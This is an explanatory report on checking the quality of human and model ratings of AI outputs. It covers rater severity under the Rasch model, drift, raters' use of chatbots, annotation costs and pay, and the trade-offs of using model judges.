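The known answer to a check item can be wrong too. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in which crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official labels. Nobody could explain the mismatch, and the team switched to another set of labels. A project that had used the original labels as check items would have penalized its careful raters. The crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower encouraged clients to attach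 a reason to each check item and let workers appeal.

### Second ratings

Duplicate rating, in which two people judge the same item, needs no answer key, but the results are easy to misread. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) analyses ratings from 18 trained raters who placed German essays on a four-level scale. Raters 13 and 16 chose the same level for 12 of 20 essays, one of the highest rates of agreement among the pairs. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on 5 of 21, and Rater 03 gave the higher score on the other 16.

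Raters 13 and 16 were the two harshest of all 18, and they agreed because they were harsh to a similar degree. Their agreement might have led a manager to conclude that Rater 03, who was among the most lenient, was the problem. Many projects send disagreements to a senior rater, who would never have seen the 12 essays on which Raters 13 and 16 agreed.

### Making raters quote their evidence

In their main experiment, McDonnell and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents to judge how relevant a web page was to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared the results with official labels:

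| Version | One worker's accuracy | Five workers combined | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 65% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Judgment and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from requiring workers to supply them. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that looking for evidence makes people think, and that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as judging honestly. The gain may also have come from careless workers going elsewhere, because newcomers took longer when they had to supply an excerpt and earned nothing extra for it. Workers who did at least 20 tasks eventually needed 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without. They made up 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments.

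An excerpt also gives a reviewer something to check. One worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted its invitation to view rescue dogs and adoption fees. A reviewer saw the mismatch and corrected what was probably a slip. Accuracy was 85% with one such reviewer and 96% with four. McDonnell and colleagues report that review fixed 82% of the original errors and introduced no new ones. That figure implies 96% accuracy, so it probably describes the combined verdict of four reviewers rather than one reviewer's.

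These reviewers were ordinary crowd workers, and a senior rater might catch more. But senior raters can still defer to the work they review. Even professional translators let some planted false error marks stand.

Quoting an excerpt to support a rating works well when an AI output contains a false sentence, but badly when it leaves something out, such as a warning about a drug interaction. In about 10% of cases, McDonnell and colleagues' workers typed a set phrase because no text on the page supported their judgment. A rater of AI answers could instead write what the answer should have included.

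Recording how long each judgment takes is easier than any of these checks, and it identifies raters who submit before anyone could have read the answer. But workers who continued with McDonnell and colleagues' task became much faster with practice, so a fixed minimum time could flag the most experienced raters.

### Separating a harsh rater from a weak answer

A low score can mean that the answer was poor or that the rater was strict. Exam boards have long used the many-facet Rasch model to tell these apart. For a rater *j* who scores output *n* on criterion *i*, the model is

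$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives a score of *k* rather than the score just below it. On the right side:

- *θₙ* is the quality of the output, which the model estimates.
- *δᵢ* is the difficulty of the criterion. Outputs may find it harder to score well on accuracy than on grammar.
- *ρⱼ* is the severity of the rater, and is higher for harsher raters.
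- *τₖ* is the threshold for score *k*, which shows how hard it is to move up to that score from the one below.

All four are in units called logits. An increase of one logit in quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

Suppose two raters score answers on a single criterion of difficulty 0, using a scale from 1 to 3 with thresholds of −1 and +1. Rater A is harsh (*ρ* = +1) and scores answer X, while Rater B is lenient (*ρ* = −1) and scores answer Y.

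| | Answer X, Rater A | Answer Y, Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality minus severity | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Chance of scoring 1, 2, 3 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| Expected score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected score from an average rater | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The two answers will tend to get the same score, although X is much better. The last row corrects for this by showing the score each answer would get from a rater of average severity (*ρ* = 0).

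To estimate severity, the developer needs some answers that both raters have scored. On shared answers of quality 0, Rater A would average 1.6 and Rater B 2.4, and the gap must come from the raters because the answers are the same. Without overlap, either direct or through other raters, the developer can't use the model to distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to get bad answers.

Raw averages can hide large differences in severity. In the German essay data, Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average score (3.45 and 3.48), but the model estimated that Rater 14 was nearly three logits harsher and had received better essays. The 18 raters differed in severity by up to 4.64 logits, despite extensive training.

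### What happened when researchers adjusted OpenAI's ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. Fifteen raters had scored four qualities of summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the four qualities.

Their version of the model gives each rater a separate set of thresholds, which lets it detect raters who overuse the middle of the scale. On the three-point scale above, a rater who rarely gives a 1 or a 3 might have thresholds of −3 and +3 instead of −1 and +1. An answer then has to be very bad to get a 1 from this rater and very good to get a 3.

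T5, which was trained on examples rather than human feedback, had the best raw average of any model. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because harsh raters had scored some of them.

Much of the change may not have been a correction. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. The researchers also could not estimate a joint statistical model, so they fitted a separate one to each source of summaries, which makes scores from different sources harder to compare. No reference labels exist to show which ranking is right. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

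The severity estimates may be more useful for finding raters who need help. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the top and bottom 2.5% on each measure. But a percentile rule always flags someone, even when everyone rates well, and it flags few people when many rate badly.

The standard model also has trouble detecting careless raters. It assumes that all raters are equally consistent (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*), so someone who scores at random may appear to have ordinary severity. The developer has to check separately how often each rater's scores differ from the model's predictions.

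This kind of adjustment cannot remove a misreading that all the raters share. The model needs a zero point, and the Council of Europe analysis sets the raters' average severity to zero. If every rater is one logit too lenient, the average is still zero, and the model counts the leniency as higher quality in the answers. If all the raters are fooled by confident errors, the answers containing them also get a higher estimated quality.

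*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows how an outside standard can reveal such an error. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. A scale built only from the models' ratings could rank them against one another, but a scale built from human ratings showed that all nine were more inclined to see hatefulness than the median human rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the Rasch model separately to human and model raters of summaries, and severities from separate fits can't reveal such a gap without a common anchor.

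### Drift

Raters' standards can change during a project. Mignemi and colleagues list learning, fatigue and adaptation as causes, and add that a score can depend on the item before it. An average answer may look poor straight after an excellent one. Shuffling the items keeps this order effect from always helping or hurting the same model, but doesn't stop raters' standards from changing gradually.

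Repeated items can reveal drift, a gradual change in how a rater scores. Suppose a rater scores 25 answers in the first week and again in the sixth, mixed in with new ones, and their average score falls from 4.9 to 4.2. If the rater's scores for an unchanged answer normally vary with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average change is about 0.28 points, so a fall of 0.7 is unlikely to be chance. If individual scores move up and down but the average stays the same, the rater is inconsistent but has not drifted.

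Repeating items reveals when the whole pool of raters has shifted its standards in the same direction, which comparing raters with one another would miss. OpenAI's 2020 checks, which used summaries from a single unchanging model, served the same purpose.

A rater who gives the same answers lower scores in the sixth week may have learned to check facts, so the later scores may be more accurate. The developer has to compare both sets of scores with reference labels before deciding whether to retrain the rater or redo the early work. The gap between repeats should be long, because raters who remember an answer may repeat their old score, which hides any drift in their standards.

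Fitting one Rasch model to the whole project can also hide drift. If a rater's severity is −1 in the first half and +1 in the second, the model will estimate it as near 0 and correct neither half. In Mignemi and colleagues' extension, raters can become more or less able to tell better outputs from worse ones over the sequence, and a score can depend on the previous item.

### Raters who use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how many crowd workers were using a chatbot to do their work. In June 2023, 44 workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, had caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this task. It classed 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on how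 cautious they made it. Keystroke records gave some support to these results. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the detector classed none of those five as AI-written.

A follow-up on another platform, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used a language model. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to different deterrents. Asking them directly not to use a language model, and showing the text as an image so that they could not copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their "own words" made little difference. Of 31 workers whom the researchers had strong grounds to suspect, only 11 admitted using a language model.

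Workers who said they had used a model finished in 21.9% less time than others, but the difference was not statistically significant where the researchers had made copying difficult. Making copying difficult can therefore leave a developer unable to use completion time to identify workers who still use a model.

Both studies concern writing, which chatbots make much quicker. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so the figures may not apply to rating. The figures are also three years old.

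OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for using AI, and one told Cox in September 2026 that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. An internal document forbids reviewers to use GPTZero or any other detection tool because "They are not reliable." It tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell raters why they are suspected, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

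The experiments on detecting AI-written text showed that human judgment of a single text isn't reliable either. A reviewer who sees dozens of a rater's comments has more evidence, but the secrecy prevents a falsely suspected rater from responding. When a rater only picks the better of two answers, there is no writing style to examine. If the rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the timing may be the only evidence.

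Some raters submit bad labels without using AI. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention, or picking the worst output on purpose to sabotage training. If attentive raters are right 75% of the time, a rater who chooses at random is right 50% of the time, and one who always picks the answer they think is worse is right 25% of the time. Constant sabotage therefore lowers accuracy twice as much per label as random choice, but it is easier to catch, because the rater would almost certainly fail the 20-item check described above. A rater who reversed only one choice in ten would still be right 70% of the time and would look like a slightly weak rater.

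### When high agreement is a warning

Raters who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another, including when it is wrong. Suppose every rater is right on 75% of pairs, the chatbot is also right on 75%, and their errors are independent. Some raters copy the chatbot and the rest judge for themselves:

| Share of raters who copy | Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
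|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 75% | 84% |
| One-third | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| Half | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Raters agree more often, but the majority answer is correct less often. Scores on check items would not reveal this drop, because each rater is still right 75% of the time. Even if the chatbot were more accurate than the raters, the developer would be paying human prices for the chatbot's judgments and mistaking its biases for human preferences.

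Different chatbots may not make independent errors. All nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study differed from the median human in the same direction. The models also agreed closely (alpha 0.758) on whether comments called for violence, even though the points on that item's rating scale did not work in the intended order.

Some quality controls would favor work copied from a chatbot. McDonnell and colleagues raised the accuracy of five workers' combined judgments from 92% to 96% by keeping the judgments whose excerpts overlapped most, on the theory that careful people find the same evidence. That was reasonable in 2016, but today the most similar excerpts might come from people who asked the same chatbot. NVIDIA's practice of keeping the most similar ratings carries the same risk.

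A developer could check whether raters are copying from chatbots by running popular chatbots on its check items and noting which items each chatbot gets wrong. A rater who repeatedly gives a chatbot's wrong answers on those items but does well on the others is probably consulting that chatbot, or tends to make the same mistakes. Either way, the rater's judgments add little information beyond what the chatbot's own answers provide.

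## What limits how far these methods can be scaled?

Every method described so far requires paid work. A guideline costs about the same to write for ten raters as for ten thousand, but training costs rise with the number of raters, and review costs rise with the number of judgments. Changing a rule adds to both, because raters have to learn the new version and someone has to correct the labels made under the old one.

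Suppose 200 raters earn $50 an hour and produce 40,000 judgments at six minutes each. The other figures in this invented budget are at the same hourly rate:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making the judgments | 4,000 | $200,000 |
| Writing and piloting the guideline | 300 | $15,000 |
| Training each rater for four hours | 800 | $40,000 |
| Having a second rater judge one item in ten | 400 | $20,000 |
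| Teaching everyone one changed rule (half an hour each) | 100 | $5,000 |
| Judging again the 15% of items that the change affects | 600 | $30,000 |

Quality measures and one rule change add 55% to the cost of the judgments. The figure in the last line holds only if the developer knows which items the new rule affects. If nobody recorded what kind of request each item contains, someone has to look through all 40,000, which would cost about another $17,000 at 30 seconds per item.

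### What raters earn and what developers pay

Expert time is the largest cost in many projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. If the 200 raters in the example were attorneys paid $400 an hour, their judgments alone would cost $1.6 million.

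Advertised rates vary widely for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, compared roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst-paying one. That category is broad, so some of the gap probably reflects different jobs. The listings also don't show how accurate the people hired are.

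Raters may earn less than the advertisement suggests. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes math work advertised at $50 an hour. Half the assigned tasks paid $25 an hour for reviewing other people's questions, and workers earned nothing for a question that the model answered too easily. Rates can also fall. Wilkins's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay.

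A developer that hires raters through Mercor pays more than the raters receive. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. That figure is everything Mercor bills its clients, and contractors receive 60% to 70% of it, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. At that split, a rater who earns $100 an hour costs the developer between $143 and $167 an hour.

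Revenue at two companies gives an idea of the industry's size and growth, though no single figure covers all of it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information also reports that Handshake now has nearly $1 billion in annualized gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January. These figures overstate what developers spend on ratings, because both companies' contractors also do other work, such as writing questions and rubrics.

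Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor.

### Training raters or adding more of them

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on training raters or on more votes per item. Clark and colleagues, who tested whether people could recognize text written by GPT-3, paid workers $1.25 to judge five texts, based on a rate of about $10 an hour. Workers who first did three practice rounds with examples got $1.75 because they had more to read. Each judgment therefore cost 25 cents without training and 35 cents with it, so $1.75 per text would buy seven judgments from untrained workers or five from trained ones.

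The same calculation as in the earlier voting examples gives the share of texts on which the majority would be right:

| Raters per text | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 57% | 72% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 76% |
| 7 | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| 15 | 50% | 65% | 89% |
| 25 | 50% | 69% | 94% |

In Clark and colleagues' study, untrained workers were right 50% of the time, so adding more votes would not have improved accuracy. Workers trained with examples were right 55% of the time. For $1.75, a majority vote of five trained workers would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for seven untrained workers.

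Training looks even more cost-effective when raters stay. The 50 cents for practice adds 10 cents to each judgment if a rater judges five texts, but only one cent if the rater judges 50. Frequent turnover removes this saving. Longreads (2026) quotes a screenwriter whom four platforms hired and dropped on seven projects between February and April 2026. If each project had its own guideline, the screenwriter had to learn seven of them, either in training that the developers paid for or in unpaid time.

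When untrained raters already do better than chance, adding more of them improves the majority's accuracy, but slowly. It takes 15 raters who are each right 55% of the time to match one who is right 65% of the time, which is about the average accuracy of Czech speakers who got feedback after every answer. For a majority to be right 90% of the time, a developer would need 17 raters at 65% or about 160 at 55%. Training that raised accuracy from 55% to 65% would be worth far more than the extra 10 cents per judgment.

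These figures assume that raters err independently and that every text is equally hard. Clark and colleagues' data don't fit those assumptions well. Untrained workers recognized only about 36% of GPT-3's texts because they tended to call everything human. Half the texts were by people and overall accuracy was about 50%, so workers must have been right on about 64% of the human texts. With seven votes, accuracy would rise to about 78% on the human texts and fall to about 22% on GPT-3's. The average would still be 50%, but the wrong answers would look much more certain. Training with examples reduced the error that voting would have made worse, and workers then recognized about half of GPT-3's texts.

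Clark and colleagues also rejected 18.6% of participants across their experiments, for reasons such as vague or copied explanations. If a developer pays for the rejected work, each usable judgment costs 23% more.

### What raters say about their working conditions

A developer can also cut costs by paying for less of the rater's time. US data workers describe how this affects their work in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025). AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, affiliated with the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Both campaign for better conditions.

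The survey had 160 respondents between April and July 2025, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The questions were tested on union members before the survey was shared on social media and through worker networks. Respondents chose to take part, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so. The respondents also included content moderators and writers, so the percentages can't be generalized to all raters of AI outputs.

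Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour, a long way from the rates that recruiters advertise to lawyers. Their answers on training, standards and time were:

- **Unpaid preparation.** 26% said they received no pay for training time, and 53% said they received none for qualification tests. Among independent contractors, 56% had unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.
- **Unclear standards.** Only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing. Half found the measures somewhat unclear, and 36% found them very unclear.
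- **Time pressure.** 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task. More than half of these people said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

The 87% reported as regularly getting tasks they aren't trained for includes people who said this happened only "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Still, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

One rater described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a task that pays for five earns $7 an hour. Raters can therefore earn more per hour by taking shortcuts that the guidelines may forbid. Those who have to check several claims in an AI answer have the same incentive.

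Other comments concern the guidelines and how work is reviewed. A fact checker in Florida said that three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession wasted hundreds of hours of workers' time, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the bad work. A rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of AI answers in the job. A business specialist who used to work on the Outlier platform described being marked down by a reviewer who was not a specialist in business. Managers discouraged appeals and advised doing more good work to raise the average.

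AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not measure accuracy, so these accounts can't show how many errors the conditions cause. But they suggest why a method that worked in a well-run experiment might work less well in a large project. Clark and colleagues raised workers' pay to cover the practice rounds. A vendor that leaves practice unpaid gives people a reason to rush through it.

### Giving the guideline to a model

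The main way around these costs is to have a model judge apply the guideline or rubric, and to keep a smaller group of trained people to check it:

1. Experts write the guideline and settle the hard cases, as they would for human raters.
2. Trained raters label a sample of the items.
3. The developer compares the judge's answers with those labels and edits its instructions until the match is good enough.
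4. The judge does the rest, and people keep checking samples of its work.

In the invented project, 2,000 human judgments would cost $10,000. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent each, 40,000 model judgments would cost under $400. Ten raters could label the sample in 20 hours each, so training would cost $2,000 instead of $40,000. Changing a rule would also cost much less, because the developer could rerun the model on everything and pay people to redo only the affected part of the sample. Writing the guideline would cost the same as before.

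The third step raises the question of which edits help. Huynh and colleagues tested several on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using student essays and the answers that Qin and colleagues' three experts had scored for how well they followed instructions. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model and the people put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the expert-scored answers, the results were:

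| What the model judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All checklist questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One checklist question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One question at a time, with three scored examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| A request for one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| A request for one overall score, with three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |

Asking the questions separately made the largest difference. When the models answered a whole checklist at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression affects every later answer. The examples helped little when the questions were separate, and the gains they brought to overall scores were not statistically significant.

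Examples and background information helped GPT-4o judge the essays but sometimes made Llama a worse judge. For word choice on one essay question, they lowered Llama's τ from 0.547 to 0.507. A developer would therefore have to retest these edits on a current judge.

Only the models used the edited rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets, whose raters had used the original ones. The experiment therefore shows how to make a model reproduce those scores, not whether the edits would help human raters or make anyone more accurate. Some of the examples also included scores from the same datasets, so they may have taught the model the raters' habits as well as the standard.

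### How errors in human labels pass into the check

A judge that matches human labels is only as trustworthy as the labels. Huynh and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4o and the average score of three experts fell sharply where the experts differed. τ was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same overall score, 0.559 when two agreed, and 0.220 when all three gave different scores. The model may have judged the divided items badly, or the average may have been a poor label. If the experts agreed mostly on very good and very bad answers, which are easy to rank, that would also inflate the first figure. Disagreements among HealthBench's physicians suggest that expertise does not remove the problem.

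Random mistakes in the labels make a good judge look worse than it is. Mistakes that the judge shares with the raters make it look better. Suppose human raters choose the better answer in 100 pairs and get 20 wrong, and the developer compares two model judges with their labels:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 20 pairs that raters got wrong | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong on the 80 pairs that raters got right | 8 | 5 |
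| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **80%** |
| **Agreement with the human labels** | **74%** | **90%** |

The developer would choose Judge B, although Judge A is right more often. A perfect judge would agree with these labels only 80% of the time, so any judge that scores above 80% must share some of the raters' mistakes. If the raters marked confident wrong answers as correct, editing a judge's rubric to raise agreement could make the judge do the same across all 40,000 items.

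The remedy is to have better-informed people recheck part of the sample. If they recheck only the pairs on which a judge disagrees with the human labels, the share of bad labels they find depends on the judge. Judge A disagrees with the labels on 26 pairs, and 18 of those labels are wrong, so an expert who rechecked all 26 would find nearly all the bad labels. Judge B disagrees on only ten pairs, which include five of the bad labels. The other 15 are among the 90 pairs on which Judge B and the raters agree, which most projects would never recheck. An expert who rechecked a random 30 of those 90 would expect to find about five bad labels. This works only if the expert decides before seeing either verdict and has knowledge, or time to look things up, that the original raters lacked.
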